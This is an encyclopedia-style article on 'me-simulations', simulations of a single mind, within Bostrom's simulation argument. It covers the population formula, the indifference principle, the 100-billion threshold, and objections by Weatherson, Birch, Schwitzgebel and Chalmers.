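# Me-simulations: one-mind simulations in Bostrom's simulation argument

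## What is a me-simulation?

A me-simulation is a hypothetical computer simulation of one person's life, in which only that person's mind is simulated in full. Everyone else is a "shadow-person", simulated just well enough that the fully simulated person notices nothing suspicious. Both terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), which is much better known for its main claim, the simulation argument. Bostrom argues that almost no civilizations reach technological maturity, or almost none of those that do run simulations of their ancestors, or almost all people like us live in simulations. He discusses me-simulations in one paragraph near the end, where he says you should believe you are in one only if there are about 100 billion of them for every simulation of all human history.

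### The simulation argument

Bostrom begins by assuming substrate-independence, the view in philosophy of mind that consciousness does not require a biological brain and that a computer running the right processes could have it too. He needs only a weak version of this view, that a computer would have experiences if it copied the structure of a human brain's computations in fine enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse.

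Bostrom calls a civilization "posthuman" once it has acquired most of the technology that physical law and the supply of matter and energy allow. Such a civilization could run ancestor-simulations, each of which simulates the entire mental history of humankind, about 100 billion lives. He estimates that one would take roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so an ancestor-simulation would need at most about a millionth of the operations it performs in one second. The simulation needs so few because the simulators can leave out most of the physical world. The computer can skip the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, which nobody inside can inspect, and generate the view through an electron microscope only when someone looks.

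Bostrom then writes down the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations, which he calls f_sim:

f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of human-level civilizations that survive to the posthuman stage. Of those, f_I is the fraction that are interested in running ancestor-simulations and have the resources to do it, and N is the average number that an interested civilization runs. The product of the three is the average number of simulated histories per human-level civilization, and the 1 in the denominator stands for that civilization's own unsimulated history. If one civilization in a hundred reaches the posthuman stage, one in a hundred of those is interested, and each interested civilization runs a million ancestor-simulations, the product is 100 and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%.

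Because N could be enormous, f_sim comes out close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is close to zero. At least one of these must therefore hold:

1. Almost no human-level civilizations reach the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all observers with human-type experiences live in simulations.

Bostrom does not claim to know which. He suggests dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three.

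The formula has no term for the number of people in a simulation. Bostrom starts with such a term, the average number of individuals who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman, but it cancels because he gives every ancestor-simulation as many people as the history it copies. The philosopher David Chalmers, in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, objects that many or most simulations would probably be more local than this. He thinks the correction arguably changes the figures by only a couple of orders of magnitude, too little to affect the argument if N is large enough. The correction for me-simulations is much larger, because a me-simulation adds one observer where an ancestor-simulation adds 100 billion, a difference of eleven orders of magnitude. Anyone who includes me-simulations therefore has to count minds rather than simulations.

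### From the population to you

f_sim describes a population, so to reach a conclusion about yourself you also need a rule for self-locating belief, which is belief about which observer you are rather than about what the world contains. Under Bostrom's rule, the bland indifference principle, if a fraction x of observers with human-type experiences are simulated, and nothing you know bears on whether you are one of them, your credence that you are simulated should be x.

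He supports it with an example from genetics. Suppose that x% of the population carries a certain sequence, S, in their so-called junk DNA. S has no effects that anyone could notice without a gene assay, and no known correlation with any observable trait. Unless you have had your DNA sequenced, your credence that you carry S should be x%. This is true even though carriers have different minds and lives from everyone else, because those differences give no clue to who has S. Bostrom thinks the same reasoning applies to being in a simulation, so long as we have no information that would let us predict how simulated experiences differ from original ones.

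He adds an argument from betting. If almost everyone is simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, almost everyone wins.

The principle is "bland" in that it applies only to hypotheses about which observer you are, and only while you lack evidence about that. Bostrom contrasts it with the premise of the Doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity will probably end soon. Under that premise, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all humans who will ever live, even though you know which century you live in.

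Some philosophers reject even the modest rule. Brian Weatherson has argued that evidence may include things outside the head, so that a person who really sees a table has evidence that a simulated person with the same experience lacks. Chalmers replies with a case in which a reliable authority tells you that half the people in the world, picked at random, have just taken a drug that makes them hallucinate normal surroundings. You seem to see a cat. He argues that you should be only 50% confident that the cat is there, even if you did not take the drug. The reply seems right when you know the proportions, as you do here, but it doesn't settle what counts as evidence that you are special.

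### Bostrom's paragraph

Bostrom discusses selective simulations, his term for simulations "that include only a small group of humans or a single individual", after completing his main argument. The discussion is a paragraph of only a few sentences in the section headed "Interpretation", after some speculation about simulators as gods. None of the main argument's three alternatives depends on it.

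Bostrom first allows that selective simulations are possible. They extend to people a shortcut he has already applied to rocks and distant stars, which is to compute in detail only what the inhabitants would notice was missing. The rest of humanity, he writes, would then be "zombies" or shadow-people. In philosophy, a zombie behaves like a person but has no experience. Bostrom defines a shadow-person more loosely, by how much detail the simulators include, and a figure with less detail than a full human might still feel something.

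Bostrom does not know how much computing power the simulators would save by using shadow-people in place of full minds, and he offers no estimate. This doubt is serious because, on his account, simulating brains takes up most of a simulation's computing power. If a convincing neighbor needs most of a brain, the simulators save little by leaving the neighbor's mind incomplete. He also says it is not even obvious that something could behave indistinguishably from a human and yet lack conscious experience. His assumption about substrates does not settle this, because it implies only that a detailed copy of a brain would be conscious. He deliberately avoids assuming that humanlike behavior would be enough for consciousness.

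The next step does not require resolving either doubt. Bostrom writes that even if selective simulations exist, you should not think that you are in one unless you think they are "much more numerous than complete simulations". This applies the bland indifference principle to simulated people. If a few me-simulations run alongside one ancestor-simulation, nearly every simulated person is in the ancestor-simulation, so by the principle you should expect to be in it too.

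Bostrom defines me-simulations as "simulations of the life of only a single mind". He says there would have to be about 100 billion times as many of them as ancestor-simulations for most simulated persons to be in me-simulations, since one ancestor-simulation holds about 100 billion minds. This compares two groups of simulated people and does not address how likely you are to be simulated in the first place.

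Bostrom must have added the paragraph between November 2001 and publication in 2003. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2001), a draft that he wrote in May 2001 and revised that November, goes straight from simulators as gods to what would follow if we were simulated, and its eight endnotes do not mention selective simulations.

Other writers described similar simulations around the same time. The economist Robin Hanson read an early version of Bostrom's paper and responded with *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), which Bostrom cites. Hanson imagined a simulation of one party at the turn of the millennium, limited at first to the people in the building and perhaps a few visible from it. If the guest it was run for wandered off into the city, the computer might erase the partygoers and fill the street with new people. Some people in a crowd might be very simple programs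 that "wiggle and mumble", like film extras. The philosopher Barry Dainton, in *Innocence Lost* (2002), distinguished "communal" simulations, which several subjects share, from "individual" ones with a single subject, where the apparent others are "merely parts of a machine-generated virtual environment". His category is wider than Bostrom's because it also includes hallucinations that future technology might induce in a living brain. Hanson drew practical advice from the possibility, Dainton asked how real such a world would be, and Bostrom estimated how many me-simulations there would have to be, relative to ancestor-simulations, for most simulated people to live in them.

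Bostrom returned to the subject in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), which describes "partial simulations". In these, a few key people are real observers, and the extras either appear only when a key person interacts with them or are generated by techniques that take less computation and produce no conscious experience.

### Brains in vats and solipsism

A me-simulation resembles some older thought experiments. Descartes imagined a demon who deceives him about everything, and modern philosophers imagine a brain kept alive in a vat and fed false signals. One difference is that the brain in the vat is a biological organ connected to a simulated world, whereas the mind in a me-simulation is part of the computation. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, calls the vat case a "biosim" and thinks that pure simulations, in which the mind is also simulated, would probably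 be easier to build in large numbers.

The larger difference is in what counts as a reason to believe the story. A sceptic about the external world needs only the possibility that you are a brain in a vat, and asks you to rule it out. Bostrom starts instead from ordinary beliefs about the world, including beliefs about what computers could one day do, and asks what they imply about how many observers of each kind there are. He grants that a vast universe might contain a few brains in vats, so perhaps you should not put the chance that you are one at exactly zero. But as long as they are rare compared with brains in skulls, you have no ground for serious doubt. He treats me-simulations the same way, which is why he can use a ratio to answer a question that at first looks purely sceptical. Dainton makes a related point about simulation in general. People can refine and evaluate hypotheses about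 the future and about what the universe contains, and each of these makes a simulated life more or less likely.

Traditional solipsism is the view that only one's own mind exists or, in a weaker form, that one can't know of any other. The subject of a me-simulation may be the only full mind in the simulated world, but other minds exist outside it. They include the people who built the computer, or their descendants, and the comparison with ancestor-simulations includes billions more. Still, a me-simulation is lonelier than an ancestor-simulation, where your friends have minds like yours. Dainton compares the subject of an individual simulation to a person with a lasting and lifelike delusion, while the inhabitants of a communal simulation can explore their world together and disagree about what they find.

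### Later names for small simulations

Writers since 2003 have used several other labels, but few mean quite what Bostrom meant. The closest is Brian Tomasik's "solipsist simulations", which he defines in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) as those with "just one richly computed mind in an otherwise superficial world". He uses "solipsish" for simulations in which several people interact in a very limited area for a short time, and gives Hanson's party as his example.

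In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), Turchin, Batin and colleagues sort simulations by size, from a whole universe down to one observer's experiences. They call simulations built around an individual "one-person-centered". They tentatively rank "observer-centered" simulations among the most probable kinds, because simulations that need fewer resources should outnumber those that need more.

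Schwitzgebel, in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, argues that if we are simulated at all, we should give significant credence to the simulation being "small or brief". A small simulation can still contain many people. One of his cases is a city whose inhabitants all exist, with nothing beyond the city limits. Chalmers adds "tiny" simulations, such as one of a person who is just waking up, with a vague sense of having lived a life, and who has not yet tried to recall any detailed memories. A tiny simulation might end the moment the person tried, whereas a me-simulation in Bostrom's sense covers a life. Chalmers also uses the term "me-like beings" for beings whose experiences are exactly the same as one's own, whatever kind of world they live in. This term is unrelated to me-simulations.

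## How many me-simulations would make it likely that you are in one?

Bostrom's figure of 100 billion comes from counting people instead of simulations. Suppose that simulators run N ancestor-simulations and M me-simulations. Each ancestor-simulation holds H people, where H is about 10¹¹, or 100 billion, and each me-simulation holds one. The share of simulated people who live in me-simulations is

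M / (M + N × H)

This is more than half only if M is greater than N × H, which means more than 100 billion me-simulations for every ancestor-simulation.

If there were 1,000 ancestor-simulations, containing 10¹⁴ people in total, and 10¹² me-simulations, all but one in a billion of these simulations would be me-simulations, but they would contain only about 1% of simulated people. It would take 10¹⁴ me-simulations to give a simulated person a 50% chance of being in one, and about 10¹⁶ to give a 99% chance.

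The ratio depends on how many people each kind of simulation holds. Selective simulations of 100 people would have to outnumber ancestor-simulations by only a billion to one. If the larger simulations held only the people alive at one time, instead of everyone who has ever lived, the ratio for me-simulations would fall from 100 billion to one to several billion to one.

### Adding me-simulations to the formula

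Bostrom's formula for f_sim, the fraction of all people who are simulated, counts only ancestor-simulations. To include me-simulations, let N and M be the average numbers of each kind that an interested civilization runs, and let f_I cover civilizations interested in either kind. An interested civilization then simulates N × H + M people. Dividing through by H, as Bostrom does, gives

f_sim = f_P f_I (N + M/H) / (f_P f_I (N + M/H) + 1)

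The only change is that N + M/H replaces N, so each me-simulation counts as one hundred-billionth of an ancestor-simulation. In the earlier example, one civilization in 10,000 ran a million ancestor-simulations, which made f_sim about 99%. If each such civilization also ran a trillion me-simulations, N + M/H would rise from 1,000,000 to 1,000,010, and f_sim would hardly change.

If nobody runs any ancestor-simulations but each interested civilization runs 10¹⁷ me-simulations, M/H is a million and f_sim is again about 99%. Almost everyone is then simulated, and each simulated person is the only mind in their simulation.

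This case is consistent with the simulation argument, whose conclusion is only that at least one of its three alternatives is true. Here the second and third are both true, because no civilization is interested in ancestor-simulations and almost everyone is simulated. But the case means that the second alternative, as Bostrom words it, gives you no assurance that you are not simulated. To give that assurance, the alternative would have to be that almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in simulating large numbers of human lives in any form. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, allow in a note that we might live in a simulation that is not an ancestor-simulation, but leave such simulations out of their calculations.

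The extended formula also gives a stricter threshold than Bostrom's, because it counts people who are not simulated at all. For most people of every kind to be in me-simulations, M must be greater than

(N + 1/(f_P f_I)) × H

In the example with a million ancestor-simulations, the extra term adds only 1% to the number required, because unsimulated people are already a small minority. If there are no ancestor-simulations, the extra term is the whole requirement, so each interested civilization would have to run more than 10¹⁵ me-simulations.

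Both versions of the formula assume that civilizations have similar populations. The original argument fails without that assumption, so Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki wrote the 2011 paper. For example, one civilization of 10²⁰ people might die out early while another, of 10¹¹ people, reaches the posthuman stage and runs 1,000 ancestor-simulations. The formula would give an f_sim of 99.8%, but the true fraction would be about one in a million, because the people of the failed civilization vastly outnumber everyone else.

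Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs, one of which assumes that such differences are not astronomically large. They show that the argument still works if civilizations that never run many ancestor-simulations have, on average, no more than a million times as many people as those that do. If the simulating civilizations have about 100 billion people each, the others would need to average more than 10¹⁷ for the argument to fail. A civilization with a steady population of 20 billion would take about 100 million years to reach that total. The extended formula also works under this assumption, although f_sim is more sensitive to population when it depends on me-simulations. This is because a civilization with a longer history has more people in each of its ancestor-simulations, but a me-simulation has only one mind, however large the unsimulated population is.

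### What a fixed budget buys

Whether simulators would run so many me-simulations depends partly on how much computation each one takes. Bostrom uses two estimates of the computing power that a human brain needs. One, extrapolated from a piece of neural tissue in the retina that enhances contrast, is about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The other, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, is 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. He allows 50 years for a life and 30 million seconds for a year, so simulating one life takes about 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations.

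Multiplying by 100 billion lives gives about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations for all of human history. Bostrom's printed total, 10³³ to 10³⁶, is less than a tenth of what his own factors give. The error dates from his 2001 draft, which used only 3 million seconds for a year and gave a total that was too low even for that figure. He later corrected the length of the year and raised the total tenfold, which left the original error in place. The error does not affect the comparison with me-simulations, because the number of operations per life is the same on both sides.

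If simulating shadow-people and scenery took no computing power, the computing power for one ancestor-simulation could run 100 billion me-simulations, so either use would simulate the same number of people. Tomasik reaches a similar result in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay. He says simulators could run about 7 billion times as many simulations of one mind as of the world's whole population. His number is lower than Bostrom's because he counts only people alive at the same time.

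Shadow-people and scenery would presumably cost something. Bostrom does not calculate the effect, but his figures allow a simple illustration. Suppose that in each me-simulation they cost k times as much as the one full mind, so that the whole simulation costs 1 + k minds. Suppose also that an ancestor-simulation costs one mind per inhabitant, and that simulators spend a share s of their budget on me-simulations. The number of people in me-simulations is then proportional to s/(1 + k), and the number in ancestor-simulations to 1 − s. The first is larger only if

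s > (1 + k) / (2 + k)

| Cost of shadow-people and scenery, in minds (k) | Budget share at which me-simulations hold half of simulated people | Share of simulated people in me-simulations if the budget is split equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 9 | 91% | 9% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |

The illustration ignores the computing power that ancestor-simulations use for scenery. Including it would lower the share of computing power that me-simulations need, but that share would fall below half only if an ancestor-simulation used more on scenery per inhabitant than a me-simulation uses on scenery and shadow-people together. That seems unlikely, since people in an ancestor-simulation share their surroundings, and the computer can generate a street once for everyone who walks down it.

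Nobody knows what k would be, and a convincing shadow-person might require simulating much of a brain. *Are you Living in a Me-Simulation?*, a forum post, argues for a low value, suggesting that the subject might need only about 10 hours a day of other people's consciousness. If the subject's own mind runs around the clock, k would be about 0.4, not counting scenery, and me-simulations would need about 59% of the budget. The post also proposes running one ancestor-simulation, recording how everyone in it behaves, and reusing the recordings as the other characters in any number of me-simulations. Reusing them would take very little computing, but a recording cannot respond when the subject says something the original person never heard.

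According to the post, a me-simulation could need at least 100 billion times less computing power than a full simulation. A 100-billion-fold reduction would leave the computing power per person unchanged, because a me-simulation also has 100 billion times fewer people. The post's estimate relies on a comparison between a room of 20 square meters and the surface of the Earth, which is about 2.5 × 10¹³ times larger. A smaller setting reduces the computing power needed for the environment, but on Bostrom's account most of the computing power goes to simulating brains, and a me-simulation still has to simulate one brain.

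In his FAQ, Bostrom argues that we are unlikely to be in a simulation that computes all of physics in full detail, because simulators could run vastly more simulations with simplified physics using the same computing power. This argument does not extend to me-simulations. A cruder model of the Earth's interior saves computing power without removing any observers, so the same computing power can simulate more of them. Leaving people out reduces the number of observers as fast as it reduces the computing power needed, and the simulators must then use some of what they saved on shadow-people to fill the gaps. For the same reason, Turchin and colleagues' claim that simulations needing less computing power should outnumber those needing more is not enough, because me-simulations would have to need less computing power per person.

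### Whole lives or moments of experience

The calculations so far count each person once, however long that person exists. This matters little when comparing ancestor-simulations with me-simulations in Bostrom's sense, since both contain whole lives. It matters much more for very short simulations, such as Chalmers's example of someone who thinks about philosophy in a room for a few minutes.

A 50-year life contains about five million stretches of five minutes. If you count people, someone who exists for five minutes counts as much as someone who lives for 50 years, but takes about one five-millionth of the computing power to simulate. The computing power for one ancestor-simulation could run about 5 × 10¹⁷ five-minute simulations of one person, again ignoring scenery and shadow-people. Simulators who used a five-millionth as much computing power on these as on ancestor-simulations would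 create equal numbers of people in each kind of simulation.

The alternative is to count observer-moments, which are short stretches of one observer's experience. A five-minute simulation then counts about a five-millionth as much as a life, so it would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ of them, instead of 100 billion, to match one ancestor-simulation. The same amount of computation again produces the same amount of experience, so short simulations have no advantage.

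There is a good reason to prefer observer-moments here. Suppose a simulator runs one 50-year life as five million separate programs, each starting from the mental state in which the last one ended. If each program counts as a new person, the simulator has multiplied the population by five million without adding any experience. It would be strange if this made you five million times more likely to be in that simulation.

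Bostrom uses observer-moments in the FAQ when he discusses simulations that feature only a few key people, but he says it is less clear whether a principle of indifference applies to observer-moments that are very different. A person who has just woken up with only a vague sense of a past may be too unlike you to include in the count. Leaving such people out would further reduce the weight of very short simulations.

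### The dispute over head-counts

Bostrom defended the head-count in a 2011 email replying to Schwitzgebel's discussion of the simulation argument. He granted that it was somewhat uncertain how many conscious companions the average simulated person has. But he pointed out that a few ancestor-simulations, with billions of people in each, would hold as many people as billions of me-simulations. He also repeated his doubt about unconscious stand-ins.

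Schwitzgebel agreed that the question was open, and replied that many future simulations might be short entertainments or contain only one mind. He wrote that he had been alone in his office for half an hour, and that if he was in a short simulation, unconscious programs could probably have faked his online exchanges with people during that time. Bostrom broadly agreed, and thought going further would require some idea of why advanced civilizations would create simulations.

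Chalmers later used the same head-count in his book *Reality+* (2022). In his reply to the book, Schwitzgebel imagines a society that runs a million simulations of one person alone in a room and one simulation of a planet with a billion people. You would then be a thousand times more likely to be on the planet than in one of the rooms. He accepts this as a reason not to divide your confidence evenly among simulations, but adds that cost considerations "might loom large". People today run many small simulations as games and scientific projects, and rarely simulate worlds with billions of individual inhabitants. Planet-scale simulations such as climate models include people only as aggregates.

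Chalmers answers that the expected ratio of a million small simulations to each large one already reflects how little computing power the small ones need. Even at that ratio, the large ones hold a thousand times as many people. As long as small simulations outnumber large ones by less than about a billion to one, most simulated people are in large ones. Counting observer-moments instead of people would make his case much stronger. If people in small simulations exist for five minutes each and those in large ones live for 50 years, the small ones contain only about one part in five billion of the total experience.

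Chalmers is right that computing requirements shouldn't be counted twice. But Schwitzgebel's comparison with present-day computing suggests that simulators might run no large simulations at all, and a head-count favors large simulations only if some exist. A simulator also needs enough computing power for a whole ancestor-simulation to run one, whereas someone with a hundred-billionth of that power could run a me-simulation. This difference would matter if computing power were scarce or divided among many small users. It would matter much less for the civilizations that Bostrom describes, since one of his planet-sized computers could run an ancestor-simulation in a small fraction of a second. They would need some other reason to run only small simulations, such as a lack of interest in large ones or a law against them.

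Chalmers says he would probably allow at least a one-in-ten chance that we are in a small simulation, if we are simulated at all, rather than relying on the figure of one in a thousand. He calls this view tentative. The higher figure is reasonable for someone who is unsure how many small simulations there are for each large one. Suppose you are 90% confident that there are a million one-person simulations for each simulated planet of a billion people, and 10% confident that there are a trillion. About 0.1% of simulated people are in small simulations in the first case, and about 99.9% in the second. The average, weighted by your confidence in each case, is about 10%, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely case.

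## Does what you know about yourself change the odds?

The figure of 100 billion applies to someone who could be any human who ever lived. You know much more about yourself, including your name, your century and what you did last night. This knowledge makes no difference if simulators pick the subjects of me-simulations at random from all of human history. But if they prefer some people, the ratio needed can be much lower for them than for others.

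### Weatherson's objection

Bostrom's bland indifference principle applies only if you know nothing that bears on whether you are simulated. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson (2003) argues that this condition is hard to state. He imagines Rat, a perfectly rational person who spent last night in a rocking chair, drinking vodka, watching baseball, listening to bootleg recordings and thinking about the simulation argument. She also stubbed her toe. Rat is almost sure that nobody else has had quite the same experience.

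Weatherson then defines a "suman" as either an unsimulated person who has had such an evening or a simulated person who has not. Since almost nobody has had such an evening, the proportion of people who are sumans is almost the same as the proportion who are simulated. Suppose Rat knows that more than 90% of people are simulated and so at least 85% are sumans. She doesn't know whether she is simulated, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman. If she applies indifference to both properties, she must be at least 75% confident that she is both simulated and a suman. But Rat knows she is not both, because a simulated suman has not had such an evening and she has.

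The natural reply is that Rat's evening is evidence about whether she is a suman, but not about whether she is simulated. Weatherson answers that no purely formal rule can separate the two properties, because one could take "suman" as the basic term and define an unsimulated person as a suman who had the evening or a non-suman who did not.

Bostrom's answer depends on what the evidence is about, not on the form of the definitions. He thinks indifference still holds if your distinctive experiences are as likely to be simulated as other human experiences. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, notes that Bostrom agrees with Weatherson in his reply, *The simulation argument* (2005), that the principle fixes your credence only before you take the rest of your evidence into account. Rat therefore starts with 90% credence that she is simulated and asks how likely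 her evening would be for a simulated person and for an unsimulated one. If it is equally likely for both, she stays at 90%. Her credence that she is a suman falls to about 10%, because anyone who had that evening is a suman only if unsimulated.

Weatherson doubts that we can treat the evening as equally likely for simulated and unsimulated people. Lacking a reason to think that simulated people have more or fewer such evenings does not give us a reason to think that they have just as many. Bostrom's assumption is fairly easy to accept for ancestor-simulations, since a copy of human history would contain roughly as many rocking chairs and stubbed toes as the original. It is much less secure for me-simulations, because somebody has to choose each subject and may do so based on what the person is like.

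Schwitzgebel raised a related objection in a 2011 exchange he published as *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument*. Even if 10,000 deluded people have thought they were Napoleon, the real Napoleon need not reduce his confidence to one in 10,000, because his grounds for the belief differ from theirs. Bostrom replied that credence should change smoothly as the proportions change, because it would be strange to be certain that you are simulated if everyone is, but certain that you are not if there is a single exception. Napoleon's case also differs from a me-simulation because a deluded man does not remember winning at Austerlitz as Napoleon did, whereas the subject of a good simulation of Napoleon would. Schwitzgebel's objection therefore applies to me-simulations only if evidence includes more than experience and memory.

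### The odds for a particular person

None of these writers gives a formula for a particular person, but it is easy to construct one as an illustration. Suppose that simulators run M me-simulations and N ancestor-simulations. Suppose also that a share w of the me-simulations are of you, so that their subjects have all your evidence, and that each ancestor-simulation contains exactly one person with your evidence. Then M × w people with your evidence are in me-simulations and N are in ancestor-simulations. If you are simulated at all, the odds that you are in a me-simulation rather than an ancestor-simulation are

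M × w / N

You are more likely to be in a me-simulation if there are more than 1/w of them for every ancestor-simulation.

| Whom the simulators choose | Your share of me-simulations (w) | Me-simulations needed per ancestor-simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who has ever lived, at random | 1 in 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Anyone now alive, at random | 1 in 8 billion | 8 billion |
| You, in one me-simulation out of every thousand | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

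Bayes' rule gives the same result and makes the connection with Weatherson's objection clearer. Before you consider who you are, the odds that you are in a me-simulation rather than an ancestor-simulation are M to N × H, where H is the 100 billion people in each ancestor-simulation. You then multiply these odds by the frequency of your evidence among the subjects of me-simulations, w, divided by its frequency among people in ancestor-simulations, 1/H, so H cancels. Your evidence is neutral, as Bostrom's principle requires, only if w equals 1/H, meaning that simulators are no more likely to choose you than anyone else.

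The shares of all possible subjects add up to 1, so a lower threshold for some people means a higher one for others. Suppose simulators devote 90% of their me-simulations to 1,000 famous people, in equal numbers, and spread the other 10% evenly over everyone who has ever lived. The threshold for each famous person is then about 1,100 me-simulations per ancestor-simulation, while for everyone else it is a trillion. If there are a million me-simulations per ancestor-simulation, only about one simulated person in 100,000 is in a me-simulation, but for each of the famous people the odds of being in one are about 900 to 1 in favor.

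The assumption that every ancestor-simulation reproduces you exactly is unrealistic, since records of what Rat did last night probably won't survive. But if only one in a million simulations of either kind gets such details right, both counts fall by the same factor and the odds stay the same. Simulators who build a simulation around one person, however, might take more care with that person's memories. If they got the details right ten times as often, the odds that you are in a me-simulation would be ten times higher.

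The formula also counts exact copies separately. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, consider someone whose brain state a computer copies overnight. They think that if one simulation starts from the copy, that person should wake up giving even odds to being the simulation, and if 100 do, odds of 100 to 1. They point out that, awkwardly, a computer that performs every calculation twice for reliability would then seem to contain two observers. But if identical copies count as one, changing a single atom in one of them creates a new observer, so they keep the separate count. Anyone who rejects separate counting should treat a million identical runs of the same me-simulation as one, which would greatly reduce M if simulators often repeat runs.

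### Choosing a reference class

Your reference class is the set of people you count yourself among, and the choice of class can look arbitrary. In the comments on his 2011 post, Schwitzgebel suggested that the simplest class might be people living in 2011, real or simulated, though he thought this too narrow. A reader asked why the year should matter any more than hair color, since neither has a known connection with who is simulated. They concluded that anyone who picks a particular class is guessing at what simulators want.

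Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, describes the same difficulty as a trade-off. If you define the class by everything you know, you leave out nothing relevant, but the class may contain few or no simulated people. A broader definition may include a great many of them but leave out something relevant that you know. Thomas provisionally defines the class as people who live on minor variants of 21st-century Earth. Details such as your name and address do not seem to him to bear on whether you are simulated.

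The class you start with doesn't affect the odds between me-simulations and ancestor-simulations. You can begin with all humans, people now alive, or people with your hair color, and reach M × w / N each time, provided that you then take account of the rest of what you know. A smaller class changes the starting odds and the later adjustment by factors that cancel. You still have to estimate w, and the reader was right about that part, because w depends on whom simulators would choose. Even if your name is irrelevant to whether you are in a simulation at all, it could matter a great deal to whether you are the subject of a me-simulation.

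### Famous people

Bostrom discusses this possibility in his FAQ under the heading "What if one is Elon Musk?" He imagines an exceptionally prominent person who wonders how they, out of everyone on the planet, came to be in that position. Simulators might well be more interested in world-historical figures than in ordinary people. If some of their simulations are partial, with only a few fully simulated people, prominent individuals would have a disproportionate share of all human observer-moments. Bostrom says this would give such people a reason to think they are simulated beyond the one everyone has. But he calls the epistemology of this kind of reasoning "murky", and he assumes without argument that the person is right to see their position as too improbable for chance.

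Suppose you are famous and start out thinking two hypotheses equally likely. The modest hypothesis is that the only people with your evidence are the original you and one copy in an ancestor-simulation. The extravagant hypothesis adds 1,000 me-simulations of you. If your reference class is all humans, your evidence is about 500 times as likely on the extravagant hypothesis, because 1,002 people have it instead of two. You should then be more than 99% confident that you are in a me-simulation. But if your reference class contains only people with exactly your evidence, everyone in it has that evidence on either hypothesis, so having it gives you no reason to favor one over the other. You should then be only about 50% confident that you are in a me-simulation.

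Lewis and Fallis (2023) argue in *Simulation and self-location* that Bostrom and Chalmers reason about self-location in an unorthodox way, and that under orthodox reasoning their premises make it almost certain that you are simulated. They compare the question with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking. The most common answer is that she should give heads a credence of one third when she wakes, since tails produces twice as many wakings. Similar reasoning would lead the famous person to favor the extravagant hypothesis, on which many more people have the same evidence. It would not change the odds for an ordinary person if nobody runs me-simulations of that person on either hypothesis.

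Fame may also affect the odds that you are simulated less than the odds that you are in a particular kind of simulation. If there are 1,000 ancestor-simulations for each unsimulated history, everyone should already be about 99.9% confident of being simulated, and being famous can add at most a tenth of a percentage point. But it could move a person from near certainty of being in an ancestor-simulation to near certainty of being in a me-simulation.

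Tomasik agrees that rich and famous people may have more simulated copies than others, because simulating them might be more useful to science and more entertaining. But in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he gives a reason to doubt that most of anyone's copies are in one-mind simulations. He writes that simulators who make huge numbers of copies of just you are probably rare, while those who simulate a diverse range of people, including you, are probably much more common.

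The more copies of you that simulators interested only in you could make, the rarer those simulators would have to be for most of your copies to be in ancestor-simulations. If all simulators had equal computing power, and shadow-people and scenery took none of it, those interested only in you would have to be outnumbered by more than 100 billion to one. If the shadow-people and scenery took as much computing power as nine full minds, the figure would be 10 billion to one. Most people can reasonably expect simulators interested only in them to be that rare. It is harder to be confident of this for Napoleon, or for whoever future historians consider most important in the present century.

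### Does the conclusion undermine itself?

Bostrom's threshold relies on estimates based on observation, including how many people have lived and how powerful computers could become. But if you are in a me-simulation, the simulators have faked most of your evidence for both. The 100 billion people thought to have lived may never have existed, and your physics textbooks may describe laws that do not hold outside the simulation.

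Birch makes this kind of charge against the simulation argument in general, accusing it of "selective scepticism". Bostrom needs good evidence about the physical limits of computation to show that simulations could be so numerous. He also needs you to lack good evidence that you have real human hands, because such evidence would count against your being simulated and the indifference principle would no longer apply. Birch finds it hard to see how anyone could know more about the limits of computation than about their own hands.

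In his FAQ, Bostrom considers two cases to answer the worry that the argument defeats itself. If we are in a simulation, the underlying reality permits simulations and contains at least one, so the third of his alternatives is true. If we are not in a simulation, our evidence about computing is sound, and the original argument shows that at least one of the three alternatives is probably true. One of these cases must hold, so he concludes that the argument does not defeat itself.

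The first case works only because the FAQ words the third alternative as the claim that *we* are almost certainly simulated. The 2003 paper words it as the claim that almost *all* people with experiences like ours are simulated, and one simulated person does not make that true. Birch observes that our simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate a single mind, and so might run very few simulations. The two cases together therefore establish the weaker claim that either you are simulated or one of the original three alternatives holds.

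Birch argues that this weaker claim does not tell you how confident to be that you are simulated. In his version of Bostrom's DNA example, you hear that 60% of people carry the sequence S, but you know that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you are a carrier, the real proportion could be anything, so the report gives you no reason to set your credence that you carry S at 60% or higher. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, he argued that assuming your evidence is accurate already makes it much less likely that you are simulated, so you cannot then reason as if you had no information either way.

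He also considers whether a simulated person could at least work out the minimum power of real computers, on the grounds that a virtual machine cannot outperform the machine that runs it. He answers that simulators could create the appearance of powerful computers much more simply, by simulating a single observer's experiences instead of building the virtual machine. That would in effect be a me-simulation, and its subject could infer very little about the world outside, perhaps only that someone there can simulate one mind.

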